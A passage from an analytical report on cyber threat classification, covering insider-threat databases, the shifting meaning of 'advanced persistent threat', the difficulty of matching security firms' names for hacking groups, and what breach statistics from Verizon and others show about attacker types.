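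These cases, like attacks by hired contractors, need two entries in any classification, one for the employee and one for whoever recruited or directed the employee. If a foreign intelligence service bribes a clerk at the engine company, an assessor who recorded only a greedy clerk would miss the possibility that the service will try to recruit someone else after the company dismisses her.

### Gaps in the data, and what has changed since 2021

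CERT's database contains only detected cases, most of which led to legal action. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) cautions that its statistics do not represent malicious insiders who escaped detection. A company may also dismiss a thief quietly to avoid bad publicity. Fraud may therefore predominate in the database partly because of what companies report and prosecutors pursue. Adding more American court cases would not solve this problem. OffSeq's *Inside the Data on Insider Threats* describes a separate study of more than 1,000 insiders by the analyst Michael Robinson, which also relied on legal filings.

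Researchers also test insider-detection software on a "CERT dataset", which contains simulated activity and is separate from the case database. A high score on this dataset is not evidence that the software would have caught the people in CERT's court cases. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 machine-learning studies that used the dataset, looking for biases in their methods.

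The 2021 guide changed the programme's aim from "mitigating insider threats" to "managing insider risk". Gardner and colleagues accept that no organisation can prevent every incident, and advise companies to decide how much loss they can tolerate and prepare to keep working through an attack. They also added advice to learn from past incidents. To support this, the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Incident Data Exchange Standard* (2024) provides a common format for recording incidents, removing identifying details and sharing them, so researchers may eventually see cases that never reached court.

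Surveys already cover some of those cases. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by the security company DTEX, analysed 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. Negligent employees caused the largest losses, according to Tarre's *Insider risk costs soar as AI reshapes workplace data* (2026). A company that planned only for the criminals in CERT's database would overlook these employees. However, Ponemon's figures and CERT's measure different things, because Ponemon also counts outsiders who log in with stolen passwords, while CERT's definition requires a person who has, or once had, authorised access.

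The definition of an insider may have to change again to cover AI agents. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) connects the revision with the growing number of AI agents working inside companies. An agent with its own login has an insider's access, but CERT's codebook was designed for people and includes questions about resignations and grievances.

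## How "advanced persistent threat" changed its meaning

The US Air Force introduced the term "advanced persistent threat", or APT, as a cover name for certain Chinese intruders. Writers now also use it for any very capable attacker, and for any intrusion that goes unnoticed for a long time. Unlike CERT's coders, people who write about APTs have never had a shared codebook that defines their terms.

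### An unclassified name for Chinese intruders

In the mid-2000s the Air Force was dealing with intrusions that it traced to China. It wanted to warn its contractors, but the details were secret, so it invited the security and technology chiefs of its main contractors to an unclassified briefing. Greg Rattray, a colonel who then headed the operations group at the Air Force's information warfare centre, says in CyberWire's *APT (noun)* that he coined "advanced persistent threat" for his presentation there, to explain how these intrusions differed from one-off hacking incidents. The Defense Department later used the same term in similar talks with other contractors, and the press adopted it.

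Richard Bejtlich, a former Air Force intelligence officer, explained the term to the public on his blog, TaoSecurity. According to its 2010 post *Is APT After You?*, each agency had its own secret names for the intruders, and "APT" let officials talk to defence companies without using those names.

Accounts differ on when the term was coined. Bejtlich had long dated it to 2006, based on conversations with colleagues at defence contractors. In *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent Threat* (2020), he accepted Rattray's date of 2007. IT Business Edge's *The Most Famous Advanced Persistent Threats in History*, which draws on the professional association ISACA, gives 2005 and describes the term as a name for a form of attack. Rattray is the best witness, although he was recalling events from 13 years earlier.

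Accounts also differ on how much the term covered. CyberWire's host calls "APT" the unclassified version of "Titan Rain", which the host describes as a code name for all the Chinese activity. Bejtlich describes Titan Rain as a single intrusion set, made famous by an article in *Time*. The blogger sroberts (2019) thinks "APT" stood for a couple of groups believed to belong to the Chinese army. All three agree that "APT" originally referred to Chinese intruders.

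### Google's disclosure and Bejtlich's three words

Few people outside the defence industry knew the term in July 2009. Bejtlich reported in TaoSecurity's *You Down with APT?* (2009) that a respected industry analyst had never heard of it. A web search excluding three companies known to use the term found 34 results. But its meaning was already shifting. The security firm Mandiant defined APT on its website as a "sophisticated and organized cyber attack", and *The Advanced Persistent Threat* (Daly, 2009) likewise described a kind of attack by hostile organisations.

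In January 2010 Google disclosed an attack that it traced to China, and within days a similar search found 169 results. Bejtlich responded with TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?*, which explains the three words as follows:

- *Advanced* means that the adversary can use the whole range of techniques. It may use a public exploit against a well-known flaw, or find a new flaw and write its own exploit, depending on how well the target is defended.
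- *Persistent* means that someone has formally given the adversary a mission. It need not be active all the time, but it maintains as much contact with the victim's computers as the mission requires.
- *Threat* means people who are organised, funded and motivated. A piece of malware is not a threat in this sense.

On this reading, an intruder who enters through an unpatched server may still be "advanced", because the word describes what he could do if that easy method failed. Buchanan later argued similarly that capable attackers use the simplest tool that works.

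Bejtlich did not count groups that steal money as APTs. When a reader asked why, someone from Mandiant replied that these thieves tend to leave once they have the money, whereas an APT keeps control of some machines for later. Bejtlich added that APT was a "proper noun", the name of particular people.

Other readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that criminals are also organised and funded and often take orders, and that an outsider could hardly prove that anyone had "formally tasked" an intruder. The problem of proof is serious, because an investigator can find the exploit and the stolen files on a victim's network, but seldom the orders. A commenter from the research company Forrester said the company would advise customers to ignore the term and think about spies, saboteurs and thieves instead. He feared that "anti-APT" would become one more item on the checklist for buying antivirus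 software.

Bejtlich's threshold for "advanced" also rose. In 2010 his most demanding example was writing exploits for new flaws, which the Defense Science Board's Tier IV teams can do. In a later interview with The Daily Swig, *Former military intelligence officer introduces idea of ‘network resident threats’*, he added custom hardware implants and attacks on satellites. He thought only a few countries could do all of this, and named the United States, Britain, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps France. That standard is closer to the Board's Tiers V and VI, and would exclude many state groups that people call APTs.

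### An actor or a kind of attack

Zeltser's *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* describes two camps, a distinction it takes from the writer Jeffrey Carr. The "who" camp used the term for a particular adversary from China, while the "what" camp used it for any attack with certain characteristics. Zeltser sided with the "who" camp but expected it to lose. Mandiant had joined that camp by 2010, when its *M-Trends* report defined the APT as a group of attackers that had been systematically breaking into American government and commercial networks. Mandiant linked the vast majority of the activity to China, but thought there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved.

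Moran (2011), in *Understanding Advanced Persistent Threats*, started from Bejtlich's definition and argued that these attackers are advanced because of their organisation. His example is a phishing email from April 2011 with a Word document that exploited a newly announced flaw in Adobe Flash. The program it installed was simple enough for a knowledgeable administrator to detect. After it infected a laboratory machine, a human operator connected within 49 minutes, looked through the disk and the surrounding network, and removed the program less than two and a half minutes after starting.

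Moran concluded that the attackers had trained staff on standby and a list of what to collect. The quick response is reasonable evidence of staff on standby, though a criminal gang could also have people working shifts. The quick exit is weaker evidence of a list, because the operator may have left after noticing that he was on a test machine. Moran could call this an "APT-style attack" without establishing who was behind it, which is how the "what" camp used the term.

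NIST chose a general definition of "advanced persistent threat" in March 2011, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and definitions* now applies it to American defence contractors. This definition describes an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can combine cyber attack, physical access and deception. The adversary gains footholds to steal information or disrupt a mission, now or later. It keeps trying over a long period and adapts to defences.

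NIST's definition ends with a phrase about maintaining "the level of interaction needed to execute its objectives", which is almost identical to Bejtlich's wording of 14 months earlier. NIST probably took it from him or from a common source. But it left out his requirement that the attacker have a formal mission and his exclusion of thieves, and it named no country. A well-funded ransomware gang that spends months inside a hospital's network could therefore qualify.

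In *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, the security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term differently, to mean an attacker who wants one particular victim. An ordinary criminal who wants a thousand credit card numbers doesn't care whose they are, so a company is fairly safe if it is better protected than most others. Being better protected than others doesn't help a company that an APT has chosen as its target. The distinction is useful, but it concerns targeting rather than capability, since a stalker also wants one particular victim and may have neither money nor skill.

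### The APT1 report

In 2010 Mandiant wrote about "the APT", but its *APT1* (2013) refers to dozens of APT groups around the world, including more than 20 from China, and describes the most prolific. "APT" now meant a class of groups that analysts could number, so Mandiant had to write "Chinese APT" when it meant the Chinese ones. Analysts then had to work out which of one firm's groups matched another's.

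The report also changed Mandiant's position on the Chinese government. It identified APT1 as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, on the basis of several kinds of evidence:

- Mandiant recorded 1,905 occasions on which the group logged in to its own attack servers. In over 97 percent of them, the intruders used Internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese.
- Two of the group's four home networks served the district where the unit had its headquarters.
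- The group had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006, and had kept its access for an average of 356 days in the 91 cases where Mandiant could measure this. Mandiant thought that work on this scale needed dozens or hundreds of operators, as well as linguists and support staff.

Each item is circumstantial, and an intruder could fake the language setting, but together they make a strong case. Mandiant could think of only one alternative, that a secret organisation with similar resources was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, and considered it unlikely.

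Mandiant continued the "who" camp's view, holding that a group is "ultimately defined by people and not by methodology". But it conceded that investigators rarely see who is at the keyboard, and that different groups share tools and sometimes staff. Investigators have to infer the actor from its operations.

Later writers used the label for a type of attacker or a level of skill. A table in a later edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* lists the APT as its example of economic espionage, alongside criminals and hacktivists. In 2022 Canada's Communications Security Establishment used the term for the top tier of skill, which again included the criminals whom Bejtlich had excluded. CyberWire's host reports that commentators now apply it even to hacktivists who stay unnoticed in a network for long enough, and recommends avoiding it.

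The definitions give different answers for the same attackers:

| Meaning of "APT" | Chinese army unit using known flaws | GCHQ at Belgacom | Highly skilled ransomware gang | Amateur unnoticed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Air Force's cover name | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bejtlich's three words | Yes, if it could do more when necessary | Yes, unless APT is a proper noun | No | No |
| NIST's general definition | Yes, if it has the expertise and resources | Yes | Yes, if it is well funded and persistent | No |
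| Canada's top tier | Only if it is also highly skilled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anyone who stays for a long time | Yes, if it stays | Yes | Yes, if it stays | Yes |

### A label that excuses failure

Moran mentions a common complaint that "APT" simply describes attacks that defenders failed to prevent. Duncan (2016), in *APT and why I don't like the term*, had heard victims use it this way. He writes that people think their own organisation is special, so they assume that whoever broke in must be an APT, although an ordinary criminal could have used the same weakness.

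Vendors had a reason to encourage them. M-Trends said in 2010 that the APT "successfully compromises any target it desires" and that conventional defences did not work. If that were true, no victim would be to blame, and every potential victim would need help from a company such as Mandiant. A year later, Securosis (2011) published a satire in which the head of "Big Security" promises to add an "APT Gauge" to his existing products for a small price increase. Duncan gives a real example, "Santa-APT", which was CloudSek's 2015 name for the supposed makers of a malicious Christmas app for Android phones. He saw no sign of an advanced adversary or of specific targets.

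The lack of a definition also made the products hard to judge. Sophos' *Can we test APT defenses even if we can't agree on how* (2015) pointed out that many so-called APTs used old exploits, for which patches existed, and the same tricks as common criminals.

These are anecdotes, and nobody in this dispute counted how often victims misused the label. The label also had some basis in fact. The computing association USENIX agreed that people often used the term to extract federal money, but noted a rise in malware that contacts its controllers only once a week or month, which makes it harder to detect.

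Under Bejtlich's definition, a company can truthfully report that an APT broke in and still be at fault for leaving its server unpatched, because an advanced attacker will use a well-known flaw when one is available. In 2010, Bejtlich warned about products that claimed to "stop APT" and observed that much of the work of countering an APT is "simply 'good IT'".

### Requirements to defend against APTs

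NIST's current guide for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified government information has the same ambiguity. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) sets out extra requirements meant "to protect against advanced persistent threats". Its final draft (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) defines an APT by its expertise, resources and persistence, without naming a country or setting a minimum budget. The draft also states that it gives no guidance on which specific threats or attack scenarios justify the requirements. Federal agencies choose the requirements they need.

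Readers have taken the term to mean countries. NIST's 2021 news release announcing the previous version referred to "state-level hackers". The law firm Wiley writes in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* that APTs are generally associated with states such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Other official texts still use the term much as Rattray did. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, about intrusions into telecommunications routers. The agencies called the intruders "APT actors" to avoid adopting a security company's name for them, such as Salt Typhoon. The intruders were having considerable success with publicly known flaws, one dating from 2018, and the agencies had not seen them use any zero-days.

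A contract might tell the aircraft engine company to "defend against APTs". If the company thinks of the intruders in the 2025 advisory, it will start by patching its routers. If it thinks of Bejtlich's few countries with hardware implants, it will inspect its suppliers. If it thinks of any intruder who stays a long time, it will keep its logs longer and set up decoy servers to catch people exploring the network. All three readings are sensible, and a company could follow one while neglecting the others.

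The Defense Department's certification programme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, avoids this problem by listing the required protections. Level 3 is for contractors who need to protect such information against APTs. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), Level 3 certifications come in the third year of a rollout that began in November 2025. For Level 3, the regulations add 24 requirements from NIST's 2021 guide to the 110 for Level 2. As with FIPS 140-3, assessors can check each item without deciding who might attack. The engine company's customers could therefore learn from a Level 3 certificate which protections it has, but not whether those protections would keep out Unit 61398.

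## Security firms' names for hacking groups and the problem of matching them

Security firms and researchers have given hacking groups more than 3,000 names, including Mandiant's "APT1." A name such as Fancy Bear or Volt Typhoon refers to a set of intrusions that one firm attributes to the same people. Firms see different intrusions and group them differently, so two names that seem to refer to the same group may cover only some of the same intrusions.

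### How a group gets its name

Analysts begin with what they can observe about an intrusion: the victim, the malware, and the domains and IP addresses that the intruder controlled. When several intrusions share enough of these details, analysts group them into a cluster and give it a provisional label. Microsoft (2023) uses "Storm" and a four-digit number. Analysts then try to establish the group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive. They may find that the cluster belongs to an already named group and widen that group's definition. They may also merge several provisional clusters into a newly named group, as Microsoft apparently did with Citrine Sleet, a North Korean group with two former Storm numbers. If analysts never learn enough, the cluster can keep its Storm label indefinitely.

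Shared tools can make several groups look like one. Winnti is a remote-access program that various groups have used since 2010. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) recounts that analysts first attributed all Winnti activity to a single "Winnti Group" and later found several groups behind it. A single intrusion can also involve two groups. In October 2025 Trend Micro reported that a group it calls Earth Estries had handed a compromised system to another Chinese group, Earth Naga.

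### What the names encode

The main schemes differ in style but contain much the same information. According to a table from Microsoft and another in Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), these five names correspond to one North Korean group:

| Firm | Name | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | UNC1069 | UNC marks an uncategorised cluster, APT a state-backed group and FIN a group after money; the number only tells groups apart |
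| CrowdStrike | STARDUST CHOLLIMA | The chollima, a winged horse, stands for North Korea, PANDA for China, BEAR for Russia, KITTEN for Iran, SPIDER for criminals and JACKAL for hacktivists |
| Microsoft, since April 2023 | Sapphire Sleet | Sleet stands for North Korea, Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Tempest for groups after money |
| Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks | Alluring Pisces | The constellation Pisces stands for North Korea and Ursa for Russia |
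| Google, since July 2026 | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | NEPTUNE stands for North Korea, CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia, ION for Iran and COMET for criminals |

In the two-word names, the first word distinguishes groups of the same kind. CrowdStrike often takes it from a name already in use or from the group's targets, as in OPERATOR PANDA, a Chinese group that attacks telecommunications companies. Google prefers a word from earlier reporting and otherwise generates one at random.

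Mandiant's numbers can never run out, but a newcomer learns little from them. Microsoft used to name many groups after chemical elements, and CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* points out that there are only 118 elements. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups when it switched to weather-themed names.

The second word of a Microsoft name can show a group's origin or its motive, but not both. Microsoft gives a group that works for a state the weather word for that state, even if the group steals money, so North Korean cryptocurrency thieves are named Sleet. Cinnamon Tempest, a Chinese group that seeks money, gets the word for criminals, so its name doesn't show its link to China. This rule lets Microsoft classify groups that fit two of the types in government lists.

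In 2023, Microsoft's naming system had weather words for eight countries. By April 2026 it had them for 23, including Tornado for the United States and Fog for Britain. Microsoft's public table lists no group under either word, although both countries have run well-documented hacking operations. A firm's list of groups depends on what the firm can see and chooses to publish, so it is a poor guide to which states attack computers.

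None of these naming schemes shows how capable a group is, so an analyst who wants to place a group in one of the Defense Science Board's tiers has to read the reports about it.

### Why the names do not match

Microsoft's table also lists other firms' names for each group. In several cases one CrowdStrike name appears beside more than one Microsoft name:

| CrowdStrike | Microsoft |
|---|---|
| LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA | Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet |
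| VELVET CHOLLIMA | Emerald Sleet, Opal Sleet, Ruby Sleet |
| IMPERIAL KITTEN | Crimson Sandstorm, Cuboid Sandstorm, Smoke Sandstorm |
| WICKED PANDA | Brass Typhoon, Leopard Typhoon |

Firms also change which operators a name covers. In January 2026, CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026) split the first of these groups into three. GOLDEN CHOLLIMA and PRESSURE CHOLLIMA are now the names for the operators who target cryptocurrency, while LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA refers only to those who spy on industrial, logistics and defence companies. The three still share tools and infrastructure. According to CyberScoop, the two offshoots had been operating since 2020, so a report on LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA written between then and the split could be about any of the three. An aircraft engine company that read such a report about stolen cryptocurrency might have wrongly concluded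 that the group did not threaten it.

Security firms disagree about which other names refer to Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese group linked to intrusions at American Internet providers. Microsoft equates it with CrowdStrike's OPERATOR PANDA and with GhostEmperor and FamousSparrow. In November 2024 Trend Micro likewise treated Salt Typhoon, GhostEmperor and FamousSparrow as other names for Earth Estries, and added Mandiant's UNC2286. But Tech Edition (2025) quotes the security firm ESET as calling GhostEmperor and FamousSparrow "two distinct groups" with few overlaps and many discrepancies.

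The disagreement affects what defenders look for. ESET's researchers had seen FamousSparrow use a backdoor called ShadowPad for the first time. If Microsoft is right, a telephone company worried about Salt Typhoon should look for ShadowPad, but if ESET is right, the discovery is evidence only about FamousSparrow, not GhostEmperor. An outsider cannot determine which firm is right, because the evidence for where each draws its boundaries is mostly private.

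### Mapping 3,287 names

Roa and his colleagues at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tried to measure the whole problem in December 2025. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. The researchers wanted to know how many hacking groups had several names in the same way, and worked in four steps:

1. They collected names from 15 sources, which together covered 13,371 reports. This gave them 3,287 names and eight "mappings", or lists of aliases. They could assign 1,307 of the names to one of 17 known naming systems.
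2. They removed differences in spelling. They corrected typing errors such as "Kimsuki" for "Kimsuky", dropped additions such as "The" and "Group", and ignored capitals and spaces.
3. They drew a graph with a point for each name, and joined two points if any mapping listed one name as an alias of the other. They also recorded how many mappings supported each link.
4. They treated every connected set of points as one cluster, presumably a single group.

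Of the 977 resulting clusters, 62 percent contained only one name, 90 percent contained four or fewer, and 2 percent contained 15 or more. The mean was about 3.4 names. Most groups still had fewer than three names after 25 years of reporting, but a few reached 10 to 20 between 2012 and 2018 and more than 30 later.

The fourth step is the weak one because it chains aliases, assuming that if A is the same group as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. This fails when the names refer to groups that only overlap. Microsoft's table lists LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA beside both Citrine Sleet and Diamond Sleet, so the method would put those two in one cluster, although Microsoft considers them separate groups.

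One wrong alias can merge the names of unrelated groups. The largest cluster had more than 500 names, mostly of groups associated with the Chinese army, but it also included Lazarus and Andariel, which are North Korean. The only link between the two parts was that the security firm Secureworks had listed "Dark Seoul" as another name for BRONZE EDISON, and Secureworks uses "Bronze" names for Chinese groups.

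A cluster of *n* names contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of supposed synonyms, so the 514 names that Roa and colleagues used in this calculation form 131,841 pairs. Removing the Dark Seoul link splits the cluster into parts of 400 and 114 names, which contain 79,800 and 6,441 pairs, and so eliminates almost 35 percent of the total. Roa and colleagues say that public information is generally not enough to decide whether a firm is right to link two names. However, Microsoft lists DarkSeoul as a name for Onyx Sleet, a North Korean group, which makes the Chinese connection doubtful.

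They could trace two other links to plain mistakes:

- *Grizzly Steppe* was the US government's name for Russian activity that included the intrusions into an American political party in 2015 and 2016. Two groups took part, APT29 and APT28. One mapping recorded the operation as an alias and so merged the groups, although Mandiant, which named both, keeps them apart.
- *Operation Daybreak* is the name of two campaigns that used flaws in Adobe Flash, one by DarkHotel and one by APT37. A Thai government agency's encyclopedia of hacking groups warns in both entries that they are different operations. A mapping that drew on the encyclopedia ignored the warning.

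A single firm can also use several names for linked activity. Mandiant has used UNC2630, TEMP.Bottle and APT5 in this way, because analysts publish under a provisional label and later connect it to a known group. If the firm deleted the old label, readers could not match the early reports with the later ones. Roa and colleagues therefore call this accumulation of names "not a bug, but a feature" of attribution.

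The researchers also found that the number of names in a cluster correlated strongly with the number of reports about it (0.92) and the number of firms that had written about it (0.88). Correlations with the numbers of regions and industries that a group attacked were about 0.7, but they fell below 0.3 when the researchers compared only the clusters' rank order, so a few extreme cases probably explain the higher figures. Groups plausibly collect names by attracting attention. But some of the correlation with reports comes from the study's method, which counts a report if it mentions any name in the cluster, so a wrong link between names adds both names and reports.

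The same caution applies to the benefit of combining names. Four linked names, including TA416 and PKPLUG, were associated with six malware families, while the 81-name cluster that contained them was associated with 321. Roa and colleagues express this as a gain of 321/6, or 53.5. If the cluster is right, an analyst who knew only the four names was missing nearly all of the group's malware. But any names wrongly included in the cluster will lead the analyst to attribute other groups' malware to this one.

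### A more cautious way to merge names

*APT-ClaritySet* (Yin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) matched group names in order to label a collection of malware consistently. The researchers gathered 1,553 name entries from more than 200 sources and estimated that these referred to about 960 candidate groups. They removed words such as "team" and standardised the spelling. They then merged two records only if their lists of aliases were similar enough, giving more weight to authoritative sources, and sent ambiguous cases to experts.

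They mention the Jaccard index as one measure of similarity. It is the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names across the two lists. Two lists of five names with one name in common score 1/9, or 0.11. One link is always enough to merge two groups in the Madrid graph, but a stray alias like Grizzly Steppe would not be enough under any demanding threshold.

When looking up a name, their system accepts a spelling match of 95 percent or more and flags matches between 80 and 95 percent for an analyst to review. Review is needed because "Kimsuki" and "Kimsuky", which share six of seven letters (86 percent), are the same group, while "APT28" and "APT29", which share four of five characters (80 percent), are different groups.

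Three analysts checked a sample that concentrated on the doubtful matches. They agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and their review led to changes in about 5 percent of cases. The high agreement shows that the rules were clear to the analysts, but the matches could still be wrong if all three relied on the same mistaken report.

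Yin and colleagues unified 45 of the 401 records with inconsistent names, or about 11 percent. Those few changes brought 9,367 of the 25,923 malware samples in the final collection, or 36 percent, under a standard name.

The counts of 960 candidates and 977 clusters are probably close by coincidence, rather than because both estimate the number of hacking groups. The Madrid researchers started with twice as many names, including those of operations and tools.

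### The Microsoft and CrowdStrike mapping

Both studies had to work from public lists. On 2 June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that their analysts had worked together to match more than 80 groups. For example, the two firms agree that Secret Blizzard and VENOMOUS BEAR are the same Russian group (CrowdStrike, 2025). CrowdStrike contrasted this work with earlier tables, in which outsiders read two firms' blog posts and guessed whether they described the same attackers.

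Neither company proposed to give up its names. CrowdStrike thought a universal standard was impractical and perhaps impossible, and Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* also said a single standard was not the aim. Microsoft added that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 would contribute to the mapping, and both told CyberScoop they were already working on it (*CrowdStrike, Microsoft aim to eliminate confusion in threat group attribution*). Joe Slowik of the data company Dataminr told the same reporter that the mapping was "not useless, but it's not revolutionary either".

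Progress since then has been hard to see from outside. In July 2026 CrowdStrike's announcement still named only the two original partners. Microsoft (2026) reissued its downloadable list with other firms' names where they applied. Its online table includes names from Mandiant and Unit 42, but this does not prove that those firms confirmed the matches.

Google introduced a new naming scheme on 24 July 2026. Its older Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant, which it bought in 2022, had separate names for the same attackers, and Google wanted one set. It renamed several dozen groups first and kept the old names searchable. Everyone else now had another set of names to match, and CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion?* called the scheme "yet another naming system". By November Google was using the new names in its research, as in *COLD RELIC* (2026), about a Russian espionage group.

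The new names can also be confused with each other. Google's MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is North Korean, while Microsoft's Midnight Blizzard is Russian, so a reader who remembers only "Midnight" could think of the wrong country.

A better mapping would also record the kind of match. Microsoft's table lists every match under "Other names", whether the two firms' groups are identical or one is only part of the other. Separate labels for "same", "part of" and "overlaps with" would have prevented some of the false chains in the Madrid graph.

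### One naming authority or many

Jen Easterly and Ciaran Martin, former heads of the American and British cyber security agencies, want a single public system for naming hacking groups that no vendor owns. In Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* (June 2025), they argue that names like Fancy Bear glamorise attackers, advertise the firms that coined the names and hide who is responsible. They think the obstacle in cybersecurity is a lack of will, since NATO has standard names for aircraft and missiles and doctors have standard codes for diseases. They say governments could help by attributing attacks faster, under agreed names, and by favouring those names in contracts.

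CrowdStrike's first argument for separate names is that firms have different evidence. A firm that protects laptops and one that sells firewalls see different parts of an attack, and contracts or national laws may forbid them to share what they know. A firm also needs a name for a cluster of activity before anyone knows who is behind it. CrowdStrike will not accept another organisation's attribution without verifying it independently.

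Hacking groups are harder to match than the aircraft NATO named, because two air forces can photograph the same aircraft and agree on its type. Roa and colleagues make a similar point about astronomy, where a catalogue gives a star's position and anyone with a telescope can check it. An intrusion happens once, on one victim's computers, and a firm that had no sensors there cannot go back and look. The open-source project MISP has proposed rules for forming names, but ESET and Microsoft could not use them to determine whether GhostEmperor and FamousSparrow are one group.

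Easterly and Martin are more convincing about names meant for the public. A newspaper reader learns more from "Russian military intelligence" than from "Fancy Bear", and once a government has made that attribution there is little reason to avoid it. Analysts still need names more specific than a country. Easterly and Martin complain that Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound alike, although the first spies on telephone companies and the second prepares to disrupt infrastructure. Calling both "China" would lose that distinction.

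Letting firms draw their own boundaries between groups is also worth some inconvenience. If they all had to adopt one authority's boundaries, an error like the Dark Seoul link would enter every firm's records at once, with no competing account to check it against.

A neutral registry could avoid much of this. Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* proposes an open system, preferably run by a trusted non-vendor body, that would link all of a group's aliases to one identifier. That would work well for groups the firms agree on. For the others, the registry would have to give each firm's cluster its own identifier and record the disagreement, which is less tidy but more accurate than choosing one firm's cluster over the rest.

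Forrester also observes that most security teams act on technical traces, attack methods, and whether a group targets their industry or the software they use, and rarely on the group's name. If the engine company receives one report on Diamond Sleet and another on LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA, it can search its network for the malware described in both without first deciding whether the reports describe the same people.

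## What breach data show about attackers and tiers

The Defense Science Board published its tiers without data on how often each kind of attacker strikes. Readers of a capability scale still tend to expect most attacks to come from the lower tiers, because the Board's pyramid has more attackers there, and they expect higher tiers to do more harm. The Board warned that capable attackers use the simplest technique that works, but readers also tend to expect strong attackers to use zero-days and tampered products, and weak ones to use phishing and known flaws.

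Public databases allow a rough check. They record an attacker's type but not its tier, so state groups have to serve as a proxy for the upper tiers and criminals for the lower and middle ones. The match is imperfect because Tier IV includes both.

### How Verizon codes a breach

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes the best-known count of breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. In 2010 it developed a coding scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), to make their records comparable. Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* describes the scheme.

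Suppose a gang phones the aircraft engine company's help desk, talks someone into revealing a password, logs in, copies the turbine designs and encrypts the servers. A coder would record four things:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | External; organised crime; financial motive |
| Action | Social (a false story on the phone), hacking (use of a stolen password), malware (ransomware) |
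| Asset | Person, server |
| Attribute | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |

One breach can involve several actions, so percentages for actions often add up to more than 100. None of the four parts measures how skilled the gang was.

Some of Verizon's rules strongly affect its results. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised person. It treats a supplier as the actor only if the supplier started the incident, so very few suppliers and other third parties were counted as actors in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), although they were involved in 48 percent of breaches. Verizon also leaves "unknown" entries out of its calculations, so its percentages for each type of attacker cover only breaches where someone identified the type.

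### Who attacks, and how often

The 2026 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders were involved in 88 percent, and insiders, including employees who made mistakes, in 12 percent. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that organised criminals made up 87 percent of the external actors and that money was a motive in 88 percent of cases. State-linked groups appeared in about 15 percent of breaches, and espionage was a motive in 13 percent.

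These shares have changed considerably. Security Magazine reported that in the 2019 edition, outsiders accounted for 69 percent of breaches and state-linked groups for 23 percent. The state share had been 12 percent a year earlier and 19 percent in 2017. ASIS International reported that state-linked groups made up 15 percent of external actors in the 2025 edition.

Part of this change comes from how the data are collected. Contributors join and leave, and for 2026 Verizon gathered more data in bulk from ransomware groups' activity and from large extortion and espionage campaigns. That adds breaches by outsiders, so the insiders' share could fall from 18 to 12 percent in a year even if insiders caused as many breaches as before. The shares also vary by region. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, state-linked groups were involved in 23 percent of breaches.

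The University of Maryland instead counts events from news reports and other public sources. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, by Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, describes 16,382 events from 2014 onwards. Researchers include an event only if it had an identifiable victim and a real effect. Criminals carried out 74.5 percent of the events up to 2025 and hacktivists 13.2 percent. States, terrorists, hobbyists and undetermined attackers together account for the other 12.3 percent, so the recorded state share cannot be higher than that.

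In Google's count of Mandiant's cases for 2024, financially motivated intrusions outnumbered state-backed ones by almost four to one. SC Media UK's *Third of Attacks Attributed to Nation State Threat Actors* reports much more state activity in data for the same year from the security company Cognyte.

| Source | Criminals | State-linked groups | Criminal cases per state case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 edition | 87% of external actors | About 15% of breaches | About 6 |
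| Harry and colleagues, 2014–2025 | 74.5% | At most 12.3% | At least 6 |
| Mandiant, 2024 | – | – | Almost 4 |
| Cognyte, 2024 | 49% | 36% | 1.4 |

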